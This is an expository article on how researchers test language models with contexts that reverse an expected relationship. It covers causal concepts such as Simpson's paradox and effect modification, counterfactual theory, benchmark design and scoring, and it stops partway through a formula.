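# Asking language models to invent worlds in which an expected relationship reverses

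## What it means for an expected relationship to reverse

Large language models learn from text that certain things go together. Wet years bring big harvests, and large objects weigh more than small ones. An *expected relationship* is a link whose usual direction most people would predict. Researchers test models by reversing such links. Some ask a model to invent a situation in which the link runs the other way, and others supply the situation and ask the model to reason within it. The description of either kind of situation is a *reversal context*. The tests have no common name because they developed separately in work on causal inference, common sense and logic.

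In most farming country, more rain means a bigger harvest, at least up to a point. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to describe a place where more rain means a smaller one. The chatbot might describe a river plain of heavy clay that drains so poorly that roots rot, or a planet whose crops grow by drying out. A drought would be a poor answer because, although the harvest is small, more rain would still increase it. The clay plain and the planet both reverse the relationship, but in different ways, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

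### Priors and stated premises

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, using an enormous body of writing, so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Almanacs, novels and news reports mostly link good rains with good crops. A model trained on such writing will give "plentiful" a higher probability than "meagre" after a sentence about a wet spring, even though nobody programmed in a rule about rain. A model's *prior* is what it predicts before it processes the context, based on patterns in its training text. Priors reflect what people write, which is related to how the world is but can differ from it.

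A *stated premise* is a claim in the prompt, the text that the user supplies, that the model has to take as true when answering the question, whether or not it is true in reality. It may be something that could be true, such as "The soil on this plain is already saturated", or something that could not, such as "Water stops wheat from growing". In either case, the answer should follow from the premise even where the prior suggests a different answer.

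Reversals are useful tests because they help distinguish answers based on the prompt's premise from answers based on the model's prior. If a prompt states that rain helps crops and the model predicts a big harvest after a wet year, the answer could have come from either source. If the prompt states that rain harms crops, the two sources give different answers. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, given identical health data, judged a drink beneficial when it was named "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was named "UltraSugar".

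The model still needs its priors, because the task is to reverse one relationship and keep the rest. A premise about saturated soil leaves almost everything unstated, including that farmers want crops and that water runs downhill, and the model has to fill this in from what it already expects.

### The sign of a relationship

Let X stand for "more rain than usual fell" and Y for "the harvest was bigger than usual". The direction of the relationship is the sign of

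P(Y | X) − P(Y | not X)

where P is a probability and the upright bar reads "given". If 60% of wet fields and 40% of dry fields yield well, the difference is +0.2. The expected relationship reverses in a context C when the difference is positive by default and

P(Y | X, C) − P(Y | not X, C) < 0.

Statisticians also measure association by the ratio of the two rates or the ratio of the odds. These measures give different strengths but the same direction, so the choice of measure does not affect whether a reversal has happened. A drought does not meet the definition of a reversal because it lowers both probabilities but leaves the difference between them positive. A place where rain has no effect doesn't meet it either, because the difference is zero.

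So far the formula describes only the association between rain and the harvest. Rain's causal effect on the harvest can have the opposite sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) retells an example from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Suppose smoking causes heart disease, but smokers in some population exercise far more than other people, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it. Smokers in that population will have less heart disease than non-smokers, even though every one of them would be better off not smoking.

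To keep the two questions apart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X). P(Y | X) is the chance of a good harvest given that rain happened to fall. P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of a good harvest if somebody makes it fall, whatever the weather would otherwise have done. An intervention of this kind cuts X loose from its usual causes, so whatever difference remains in Y must come from X. The causal effect is then

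P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y | do(not X)).

*A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) calls cases in which association and effect have opposite signs "inverse causation". A request for a place where more rain "means" a smaller harvest is therefore ambiguous. The place could be one where rain damages crops, or one where the rainy districts happen to be poor.

### A condition that changes the effect

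The clay plain reverses the effect itself. Let W measure how waterlogged the ground is, from 0 (free-draining) to 1 (standing water), let R be the amount of rain, and suppose the harvest H follows

H = H₀ + (2 − 3W) × R

where H₀ is what the field would yield with no rain at all. Each extra unit of rain then changes the harvest by 2 − 3W. On free-draining ground that is a gain of 2. At W = 0.5 it is a gain of only 0.5, at W = 2/3 it is nothing, and at W = 1 each unit of rain costs a unit of harvest. The sign flips once W exceeds 2/3. Statisticians call this *effect modification*, or interaction: a further condition changes what the cause does.

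An inventor who takes this route has to find a condition that affects the mechanism, set it high enough, and explain how it makes a helpful effect harmful. Here, water fills the pores in the soil, the roots run out of air, and more water makes things worse. Saying that the soil is rather damp is not enough, because half-waterlogged ground reduces the effect of rain to a quarter of its usual size but leaves it positive.

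The equation assumes that waterlogging is fixed before the rain arrives. If the rain itself causes the waterlogging, the result changes. Suppose W rises in proportion to rain, so that W = kR. Then H = H₀ + 2R − 3kR², and one more unit of rain changes the harvest by roughly 2 − 6kR, or 2 − 6W. The sign now flips at W = 1/3, because each new shower waters the crop but also waterlogs the ground further, which reduces the benefit of the rain that has already fallen. Both assumptions are coherent, but a passage that switches between them will get its own turning point wrong.

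The effect of rain can also differ between fields in the same place. If waterlogging varies across the plain and is unrelated to where the rain falls, the average effect of a unit of rain is 2 minus three times the average of W. More rain can then shrink the district's harvest while increasing the harvest from fields on the one sandy ridge. Whether that counts as a reversal depends on whether the question was about the district or about every field in it.

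### Groups mixed in unequal proportions

In *Simpson's paradox* the association reverses but the effect stays the same. The standard example comes from *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986), which compared ways of removing kidney stones. It counted a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients, and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, succeeded in 289 of 350. (Shock waves had the best results, at 92%, but the usual account omits them.) When the same patients are sorted by the size of their stones, the ranking of the two operations reverses.

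| Operation | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole operation | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery does better on small stones and better on large ones, and worse overall. Bottou and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, give the reason: doctors knew how big the stones were and chose the gentler operation for the easier cases. Three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, against 23% of the keyhole patients. Each overall rate is an average of the two rates to its left, and the averages use different weights:

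Open surgery: 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73% = 78%

Keyhole operation: 0.77 × 87% + 0.23 × 69% = 83%

To estimate what the operations do, one has to use the same weights for both. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% large. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) applies those shares to each operation, which amounts to the formula

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

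with z running over the stone sizes. The result is about 83% for open surgery and 78% for the keyhole operation, so the two headline figures very nearly change places.

In the 1986 data, open surgery's lead on small stones depends on one type of operation, the ureterolithotomy (removal of a stone from the tube below the kidney). Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention*, reproduce the figures for each operation but omit ureterolithotomies, because their method needs patients with both sizes of stone in every treatment group. Subtracting their figures from the totals leaves 43 ureterolithotomies, all on small stones and all successful, which the familiar "81 of 87" includes. Without them, open surgery cured 38 of 44 patients with small stones, or 86.4%, against 86.7% for the keyhole operation. Open surgery keeps its 4-point lead on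 large stones, but only 80 keyhole patients had large stones, few enough for chance to produce a gap of that size.

A clean reversal still appears within one type of open operation, the group that Loukas and Chung label nephrolithotomy/pyelolithotomy. It succeeded more often than the keyhole operation for both small stones (92%) and large stones (71%), but less often overall (72%). Its odds of success relative to the keyhole operation rise from 0.54 to 1.28 once Loukas and Chung balance the stone sizes. Only 13 of its patients had small stones, so the table is sound as arithmetic but weak evidence about surgery.

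People often confuse Simpson's paradox with effect modification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them with another of Cartwright's examples, in which swallowing an acid poison usually kills, but not if the person has also swallowed an alkali poison, because the two cancel out. This is effect modification, since the acid's effect differs between groups. In Simpson's paradox, the relationship has the same direction in every group but the opposite direction when the groups are combined. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) defines the paradox by this difference in sign between the overall association and the association within groups. In early Covid-19 figures, for example, the fatality rate was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within each age group.

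To invent a world with a Simpson reversal, a writer needs a grouping that is related to both rain and harvests, and the right numbers in each group. Suppose the hills have thin soil and the valley has rich silt. In the hills, 30% of wet fields and 20% of dry fields yield well; in the valley, the figures are 90% and 80%. Rain helps by ten points in both places. Suppose also that nine in ten wet fields are in the hills and nine in ten dry fields are in the valley. Overall, 36% of wet fields then yield well, compared with 74% of dry ones. If the same proportion of fields were wet in the hills as in the valley, no reversal could occur. The success rates also have to overlap. If the lowest rate among wet fields were higher than the highest rate among dry fields, no mix of hill and valley fields could reverse the result. In simulations that the encyclopedia cites, chance produced a full reversal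 in at most about 3% of tables, so a writer who just makes up plausible numbers will almost certainly not get one.

The passage also has to establish what causes what. Rain does not create hills, so comparing wet and dry fields within the hills is fair. But if the writer sorts the fields by how waterlogged they were at the end of the season, and the rain caused the waterlogging, then comparing fields within each group removes the damage that rain did, and rain looks harmless. The encyclopedia gives the example of birth control pills, which promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent clots by preventing pregnancy. Sorting the women by pregnancy leaves out the clots prevented in this second way, so it does not show the pills' total effect. A table of figures cannot show whether sorting is appropriate, because either causal story could have produced the same figures.

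Even the right grouping may not be enough to show which treatment is better. In a post called *Confounding*, Léon Bottou asks whether the availability of an experienced surgeon affected both the choice of operation and its outcome, and whether accounting for it would reverse the kidney-stone result again. Nobody can say, though assigning the operations at random would have removed the doubt. Someone inventing a world can remove it by stating that nothing else differs.

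### Cases that never reach the record

A relationship can also reverse because of how cases are selected. Imagine 200 wet fields and 200 dry ones, with good harvests on 60% of the wet fields and 40% of the dry. An insurance office keeps a file on every wet field, in case of flood claims, and on every field with a good harvest, for valuation. Its files cover all 200 wet fields, 120 of which had good harvests, but only the 80 dry fields that had good harvests. The rate of good harvests on wet fields minus the rate on dry fields is therefore 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 in the files, but +0.2 across all 400 fields.

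The distortion here comes from looking only at cases that share an *effect* of both rain and harvest, namely having a file. In Simpson's paradox, it comes from ignoring a common *cause*, such as the size of the stone. Two unrelated things will usually become associated among cases selected by an effect they share. An inventor who uses this route has to describe the rule by which cases enter the record, and that rule has to depend on both rain and harvest. If the office kept files only on good harvests, every field on file would have done well, and the clerk would find no association.

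This counts as a "place where more rain means a smaller harvest" if the question was about what an observer there would see. If the question was about the effect of rain, one could fairly object that it doesn't count, since nothing about the place has changed.

### A different law of nature

On a planet where crops grow by drying out, the usual relationship between water and growth reverses because its inventor stipulates that water slows plant growth. That law is the mechanism, so nobody can object that one is missing, and the world needs no clay, hills or clerks to explain the reversal.

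That makes it the easiest reversal to write, and a bare declaration is weak evidence about the writer, who only has to know which way the relationship should point and needs no knowledge of soil or of how averages behave. Working out the consequences is harder. On a planet where rain harms crops, the deserts would be the farmland and irrigation would be sabotage. Farmers would put roofs over their fields, and rivers would run between bare banks. If villagers in the story pray for rain before the harvest, the writer has slipped back into the old expectation. The declaration also leaves open whether the plants drink at all, and whether the farmers do. In each case, the writer has to decide whether to keep an ordinary fact or give it up.

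### Other places, and the same field with less rain

Papers on language models often call all of these scenarios "counterfactual", but Pearl uses the word more narrowly. He sorts causal questions into three levels. *Association* is about what we learn from seeing, such as whether wet years on the clay plain have poor harvests. *Intervention* is about doing, such as whether seeding the clouds over the plain would lower its harvests. A *counterfactual* takes a case that has already happened and changes one thing in it. For example, if a field had a wet spring and yielded ten tonnes, we can ask what it would have yielded that same year with less rain.

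The rain equation illustrates the difference. Suppose the field has W = 0.8, so each unit of rain changes the harvest by 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 tonnes. It got 3 units and produced 10 tonnes, so 10 = H₀ − 1.2 and H₀ is 11.2. If it had got 1 unit instead, with the soil and everything else about the field unchanged, it would have produced 11.2 − 0.4 = 10.8 tonnes. The wet spring therefore reduced this field's harvest by 0.8 tonnes. A general statement about clay plains could not have given the 10.8, because that figure depends on this field's H₀, which had to be calculated from its actual rain and harvest.

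An invented place where rain hurts the harvest is a *hypothetical context*. Inventing one requires less than the task about the field above, because there is no actual field to stay faithful to and no outcome to reason back from, and the author can fill in the rest freely. A model could be good at inventing such places and still fail at the field above, where it must also work out what the known outcome implies.

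Philosophers have long asked what should stay the same when one thing changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the problem with Nelson Goodman's example of a match. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" assumes that there was oxygen and that the match was dry, and Goodman could not find a way to specify such background facts without circularity. Adding facts can also reverse the conclusion more than once. If more rain had fallen, the harvest would have been bigger. If the ground had also been waterlogged, it would have been smaller. If the crop had also been rice, it might well have been bigger again.

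David Lewis answered by comparing possible worlds. On his account, "If A, then C" is true when C holds in the nearest worlds where A holds. In his example, as the course handout *Counterfactuals* (2025) paraphrases it, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" means that kangaroos topple over in the worlds most like ours where they have no tails. Distant worlds in which kangaroos walk on crutches do not make the claim false.

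It is difficult to define what makes a world "most like ours". Kit Fine objected in 1975 with a story about President Nixon and a button that launches nuclear missiles. Had Nixon pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the launch seems far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 with a ranking. Avoiding large, widespread breaches of natural law matters most, followed by matching the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then by avoiding even small, local breaches. Rough resemblance in particular facts counts for little or nothing. The short circuit would add a small breach and gain only rough resemblance, so a world with a nuclear war ranks as more similar to ours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ranking has counterexamples of its own, and critics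 doubt that similarity is the right idea at all.

In the rain example, the ranking separates the two answers the chatbot might have given. Waterlogged clay breaks no law of nature, because it only puts a familiar kind of soil in a particular place, whereas crops that grow by drying out break the laws of plant growth everywhere. The nearest worlds in which more rain means smaller harvests are therefore the ones with bad drainage.

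## How reversal prompts are written, controlled and scored

When a chatbot correctly predicts that more rain will shrink the harvest on a clay plain, it may have worked this out from the description of the soil. It may also have repeated a sentence from the prompt, recalled a fact about wet fields, or guessed that a strange question has a strange answer. To tell these explanations apart, researchers ask the same question in several prompts that differ only in the context before it, then compare the answers.

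### A matched set of prompts

The rain example is set in an invented district called Orrin. Every prompt below except the last ends with the question "After a wetter spring than usual, will Orrin's wheat harvest be bigger, smaller or about the same, or is it impossible to tell?"

| Condition | Text of the prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| No context | (the question alone) | Bigger |
| Irrelevant context | "In Orrin, iron gets lighter as it rusts." | Bigger |
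| Reinforcing context | "Orrin's sandy soil dries out within days, and its wheat is always short of water." | Bigger |
| Reversal by declaration | "In Orrin, rain stunts wheat, so the wetter the spring, the smaller the harvest." | Smaller |
| Reversal through a mechanism | "Orrin is a basin of heavy clay with no drainage. Even in dry springs, the wheat's roots are short of air." | Smaller |
| Open request | "Describe a place where more rain makes the wheat harvest smaller, and explain why." | A passage to judge |

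Asking the question without any context measures the model's prior. If the model does not answer "bigger", it lacks the expectation being reversed, so the item cannot test it. The reinforcing context gives the model something to read without changing the answer. If the model does badly on that prompt too, the reversal is not causing the trouble. The two reversals differ in how much the model must infer. The declaration contains the answer, whereas the clay passage never mentions the harvest, so the model has to supply the fact that roots need air.

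Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) used a similar set in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, with several items about heavy rain. In one reinforcing item, the premise was that excessive rain causes flooding, and the question was whether it damages infrastructure. In a contradicting item, the premise was that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether it promotes cactus growth. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right at least 90% of the time with reinforcing contexts but only about half the time with contradicting ones, which is no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions. The cactus item is a reason for some caution about the second figure, because "no" is a defensible answer. A bigger desert has room for more cactuses, but nothing in the premise stops heavy rain from rotting the ones already there.

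### Where the items come from

Some researchers change a rule by hand. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked models to add in base 9 instead of base 10, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The right answer to such an item is easy to establish, but a model may be able to reach it without reasoning about the changed version. In a logic task, Wu and colleagues made sensible premises false, for example by replacing "dogs" with "headphones". A model could swap the words back and solve the familiar version.

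Negating a premise automatically takes less work. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) does this to turn a premise about mortal men into "All men are immortal". However, negating a relationship does not necessarily reverse it, because "more rain does not make the harvest bigger" is also true where rain has no effect.

Another method is to invent the names. Zhou, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *RICA*, told models that a "prindag" is lighter than a "fluberg" and asked whether the prindag should float more or less. No text about prindags exists, so the model cannot recall the answer. Invented names don't change the familiar relationship between weight and floating, so a reversal needs a further premise, such as a sea in which lighter things sink.

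RICA contains about 257,000 statements, and people checked 10,000 of them. Without further training, the models of the time, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, did no better than chance. They also showed a positivity bias like that of human language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. Invented names do not remove this kind of bias, so a reversal test needs "more" to be the right answer as often as "less". A writer can arrange this by swapping the two names in half the items.

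Paid writers can supply more varied contexts. In *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024) collected 11,245 *defeaters*, which are added facts that weaken or overturn a normally sound causal claim. For the claim that an earthquake will damage a country's economy, a defeater might be generous aid from neighbouring countries. Three other people voted on each defeater. The writers kept returning to the same topics, such as exercise and weight loss, so Cui and colleagues gave them keywords that GPT-3.5 had generated.

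Most defeaters weaken or cancel an effect without reversing it. For example, foreign aid may cancel the damage from an earthquake, but it does not make earthquakes good for the economy. Cui and colleagues define causal strength on a scale from 0 to 1, which cannot represent an effect of the opposite sign. To get reversal contexts from this collection, someone would have to pick out the cases where the sign changes.

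Reversals can be taken from published research instead of invented. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,490 causal claims extracted from 2,595 economics and finance studies, each with the study's setting and the direction of the reported effect. For example, a minimum-wage rise may reduce employment in one labour market and not in another. The drawbacks are that a study may be in the model's training data and that related studies usually agree. When the task is to predict an effect's direction in one setting from its direction in another, copying the given direction scores 70%, so a model's overall score means little unless pairs with different directions are scored separately.

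Language models can also write the items, which researchers then filter. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write three questions about each of 4,145 passages: one about a cause or effect in the passage, one about what a new action would lead to, and one about what would have happened if the past had been different. For the last question, they told the model to make a change that was "specific and imaginative, not just a simple negation of the event", and suggested altering the event's timing, intensity or method. For example, the model could change when the rain fell instead of writing that it did not fall.

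People then edited the METER questions and voted on which to keep, but some errors remained. In one published sample, the question is why Aimery of Cyprus took the title of king around April or May 1196, and the answer key lists a letter the Pope wrote that December as the cause. The passage uses the letter as evidence that Aimery was already king, not as the reason he took the title.

Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 93.5% of METER's questions about causes and effects, but 73.1% of those about a different past. Errors in the answer key may explain part of that drop, but probably not all of it, because students who answered a sample of 100 items scored 95.8% and 91.0%.

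To guard against memorised answers in METER, Li and colleagues showed three models each cause and effect without the passage, and kept only the pairs that all three judged to be unrelated. This filter removes every relationship with a strong prior. A reversal test needs those relationships, so it should instead keep the items on which models agree before they see any context. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) filtered this way in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, a study of how models handle documents containing errors. They kept a question only if every model answered it correctly at least 80% of the time without the document, and 86 of 142 questions passed.

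In *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026), a prompt titled "Counterfactual Context Generation" has GPT-4o mini replace the answer in a passage, such as a name or a date, with another of the same type and leave everything else alone, which is a simpler task than the title suggests. A filter then scores each new passage on whether another model gives the intended answer after reading it, and on whether reading it made that answer easier to predict. This filter would be useful for reversals, where the second check would catch a supposed reversal that the model would have predicted without the passage.

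Models have sometimes failed to write a reversal when asked. *What If the TV Was Off?* (2023) describes using ChatGPT to turn yes-or-no questions about images into hypothetical ones with the opposite answer, but ChatGPT often left the answer unchanged. A revised prompt told it to flip the answer first, then work out what would make the new answer true.

### Right answers without reasoning

A model may learn to reverse its usual answer whenever a context looks odd, and so get both reversed Orrin prompts right without reasoning about rain. The irrelevant context can expose this habit, because the right answer there is still "bigger", but only if the irrelevant statement is odd too. One of the irrelevant contexts that Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 was that fatty food causes heart attacks, which is true and would not trigger the habit. Their example for a later experiment, which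 asks what country the Eiffel Tower would be in if New York were in Canada, is a better control.

Another shortcut is to restate the declared reversal. If the prompt links wet springs to small harvests, a model can answer "smaller" just by matching words. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested five models, including GPT-3. All five could override real-world knowledge when given a hypothetical premise, but in most of them the effect seemed to come from simple word associations.

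The control is to ask about a consequence that the prompt doesn't state. Suppose two farms in Orrin are identical except for a glass roof that keeps the rain off one farm's wheat. Which will harvest more after a wet spring? The answer is the farm with the roof, which the declaration doesn't state. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) uses the same contrast to test image generators. Each of its 1,092 groups has one prompt that follows ordinary natural law, one that changes the law and describes what the picture should show, and one that changes the law and leaves the image generator to work out the result.

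A model can also recall a known exception instead of making the inference the test is meant to prompt. Farming handbooks explain that waterlogging harms wheat, so a model given the clay passage may just remember this. The open request has the same weakness, since "a place with bad drainage" is a stock answer. Familiarity matters even when the rule change is small. Wu and colleagues found that models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer.

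Testers can keep a model from simply recalling a known exception by choosing a relationship that has no documented one. For example, a candle gets shorter the longer it burns, and a model asked to reverse that has to make something up. But such a reversal will usually break a law of nature, which makes it harder to judge whether the rest of the world makes sense. Testers also can't be sure that no exception exists, because they can't search all of a commercial model's training data, which may well include a fantasy novel with a candle that grows as it burns.

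### Checking that the model understood the premise

A model that answers "bigger" after reading about Orrin's clay may have misunderstood the passage, or understood it but failed to reason from it. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) separates the same two steps, interpreting the change and then reasoning coherently in the changed world. To tell which step failed, Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, a much simpler question whose answer also differs between the default and the altered world. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one (20 follows 18). For the altered chess game, they asked where the knights and bishops start.

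For the clay passage, a check could ask whether Orrin's wheat roots get enough air in a dry spring. If the answer is yes, the model has missed the premise, and its answer about the harvest reveals little about its reasoning. If the answer is no but the model still predicts a bigger harvest, the failure came later in its reasoning. The declared reversal can't have a separate check, because asking whether rain helps or harms Orrin's wheat almost repeats the main question. That prompt alone tests little beyond comprehension, so the question about the glass roof is needed to test reasoning.

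Wu and colleagues chose their checks by intuition, and a check can itself be difficult. To test whether a model understood an invented programming language that counts from 1 instead of 0, they had it run short programs, a simpler version of the main task. A model that is bad at running programs could fail this check even if it understood the counting rule.

A model can also understand a premise without agreeing to assume it. If a user writes that rain stunts wheat and gives no sign that this is a thought experiment, the user may be mistaken, and a good assistant might point that out. Luo and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that argued for a wrong answer, and treated flagging the conflict as desirable. About a third of the multiple-choice responses flagged it, and those responses were much more likely to keep the model's original answer. In a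 reversal test with the same wording, keeping the original answer would count as a failure.

The prompt should therefore include an instruction such as "Treat the passage as true, even where it contradicts what you know." A default answer is then clearly an error, though the instruction does not prevent such errors, at least in older models. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) told 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, to reason only from the premises. The models averaged 72% on problems that fitted their knowledge and 58% on problems that conflicted with it.

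When Joishy and colleagues asked beforehand whether the conclusion was believable, the 14-point gap shrank to 7 points. A preliminary question can change the result it was meant to explain, which is a good reason to put the comprehension check in a separate conversation, as Wu and colleagues did for most of their tasks.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose a model answers 100 matched items, each with the same four possible answers as the Orrin question. It gets 90 right in the default condition, where the prompt gives no context, and 60 right when the context reverses the relationship. In 34 of its 40 errors on the reversed items, it gives the default answer. With an odd but irrelevant context, it wrongly gives the reversed answer 15 times.

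The *reversal gap* measures how much worse the model does when the relationship reverses. It is default accuracy minus accuracy on the matched reversed items, or 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. Because the items are matched, between 30 and 40 of them must have gone from right to wrong, depending on how many of the 10 default errors became correct answers in the reversed versions. With only 100 items, the margin of error on the gap is roughly ±9 to ±13 points.

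The reversed items might be harder, so a gap does not show that the prior caused the errors. Difficulty is hard to match. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has an extra digit, while sums in base 9 tend to be longer. If the model also scored about 90 with the reinforcing context, the extra reading would not explain the gap.

A *prior-consistent error* is a wrong answer that would have been right in the default condition. Here, 34 of the 40 errors (85%) are prior-consistent. If the model had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, about 13 would have been. The model's errors therefore strongly favour the prior, which confusion alone would not produce. The measure needs more than two possible answers, because if the only choices were "bigger" and "smaller", every error on a reversed item would be prior-consistent by definition.

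*Over-reversal* means giving the reversed answer when the context offers no reason for it. The rate here is 15%, but some of those answers may be ordinary mistakes. If the model also gave the reversed answer to 4 of the items with no context, the odd sentence accounts for a net increase of 11. Over-reversal could also explain some of the correct reversed answers. If the model reverses 15% of its answers whenever a premise looks strange, as few as 45 of its 60 correct reversed answers may have depended on what the passage said.

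### Judging an invented context

The open request has no answer key, so somebody has to judge the passage that the model writes. A good one meets five criteria:

1. The relationship does reverse. More rain has to reduce the harvest, and a weaker benefit is not enough.
2. The world is coherent. If wet springs ruin the crop, the price of grain should not fall after them.
3. The passage gives a mechanism that leads from the rain to the loss.
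4. Little else changes. Wheat is still wheat, and people still want to eat it.
5. An independent reader, who has not seen the request, reads the passage and predicts a smaller harvest.

Suppose a model describes a valley where beetles breed in puddles and their larvae eat the wheat. This answer is promising, but the model also has to establish that the larvae eat more wheat than the extra rain adds. Otherwise the reversal depends on a quantity the model has left out.

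An answer set on a coast where people harvest sea salt from shallow pools, and rain dilutes the brine, is harder to score. The relationship does reverse and the mechanism is clear, but "harvest" now means something else. The answer fails the fourth criterion if the request was about wheat, though it may be the cleverest answer available if the request was only about "the harvest".

The fourth criterion also conflicts with originality. Kehelella and Dutta prompt for the smallest possible edit, which keeps everything else fixed but leaves nothing to invent. METER prompts for imagination, and an imaginative change tends to change other things too. Testers have to decide whether they want minimal or imaginative changes before they compare scores.

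Reading hundreds of passages is slow, so researchers often have another language model do it, but that model's own priors can affect its judgments. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate matched the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, which the judge was still supposed to follow. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges often rejected candidates that plainly agreed with the reference. More detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem.

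In a reversal test, a judge like that would mark correct reversed answers as wrong and so exaggerate the reversal gap. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% in the same experiment, so the problem may be small with current models. But deciding whether an invented world is coherent is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, and a judge that compares answers well may still reject a world for being unfamiliar.

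Model judges can also reject good claims. Three models scored every claim in *EconCausal* and removed 27.3% of them. Economists who checked a sample of 206 claims approved 83.5% of the sample, and 86.6% of the claims in it that the models kept. Those percentages imply that the models rejected about 49 claims in the sample, including about 36 that the economists approved.

Researchers can test how far to trust a judge by slipping in passages with known faults, such as one in which a drought shrinks the harvest without reversing anything, and counting how many it misses. Cui and colleagues tested their human annotators this way. They included in each task a cause and effect whose correct label they already knew, and discarded the work of anyone who got it wrong.

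## Experiments in which the model writes the context that reverses a judgement

In several experiments similar to the open request about Orrin's wheat, a model reads a short text that leads most people to one conclusion and has to write something that leads them to another. It may add a fact, write an explanation or a hypothesis, or edit the text. Most of these experiments ask for a different conclusion rather than a reversed relationship.

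### Facts that undermine a conclusion

Someone who hears that a drinking glass fell will probably infer that it broke. If they then learn that it fell onto a pile of laundry, they will probably change their mind. Logicians call this *defeasible inference*, because new information can defeat a conclusion that was reasonable before. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) turned it into a writing task.

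In one of their items, the premise is that somebody has a pool party, and the hypothesis is that they wanted to spend time with friends. The model has to write one sentence that makes the hypothesis either less likely (a defeater) or more likely (a supporter). One human writer's defeater was that the party was a family reunion. If A is the premise, H the hypothesis and D the added sentence, a defeater satisfies

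P(H | A, D) < P(H | A)

where the probabilities are the ones a human reader would assign.

The laundry makes a fallen glass less likely to break, but a glass that stays on the shelf is still safer. Like most defeaters, the laundry weakens the relationship without reversing it. Falling would protect the glass only if the context included something more, such as a wall about to collapse onto the shelf.

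Rudinger and colleagues collected defeaters and supporters from 230 crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test. The workers were not allowed to contradict the premise or simply negate the hypothesis. The researchers then trained several models on these sentences and had three raters judge each sentence the models wrote on a five-point scale, from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". The table gives the share of sentences that had the intended effect, counting defeaters and supporters together.

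| Type of item | People | GPT2-XL | Bart-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of scenes | 83% | 64% | 38% |
| Everyday events and their causes or effects | 78% | 62% | 30% |
| Social norms | 87% | 68% | 34% |

Defeaters were harder to write than supporters for both people and GPT2-XL. Raters recognised 69% to 85% of the human-written defeaters as defeaters, compared with 87% to 90% of the supporters. GPT2-XL's defeaters succeeded 17 points less often than its supporters, which puts their success rate at roughly 56%, about 20 points below that of human-written defeaters.

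Some failures were sentences that shifted the judgement in the wrong direction. When asked for a supporter of "It is wrong to kill an animal", a model wrote that you are trying to save a child's life, which is a good defeater. Rudinger and colleagues compared each model's five best defeaters for an item with its five best supporters. In GPT-2 models, the same sentence appeared in both lists for 34% to 48% of items, and in Bart models for more than 96%. A model that produces the same sentence for both purposes has generated something relevant to the hypothesis without distinguishing whether it strengthens or weakens it.

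### Defeaters for causal claims

Cui and colleagues' collection of defeaters, δ-CAUSAL, applies the same idea to causes and effects. The model reads a cause, an effect and the time between them (for example, an earthquake followed months later by an economic decline), then writes a fact that weakens the link. The effects all come months to centuries after their causes, because shorter intervals leave little time for anything to intervene.

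Cui and colleagues wanted a score that would fall when somebody adds a defeater and rise when somebody adds a supporter. Their measure, CESAR, starts from a language model called BERT, which represents each word as a list of numbers. They trained it so that words for causes and words for their effects get similar lists. The score for a cause C and an effect E is

strength(C → E) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × |cos(cᵢ, eⱼ)|

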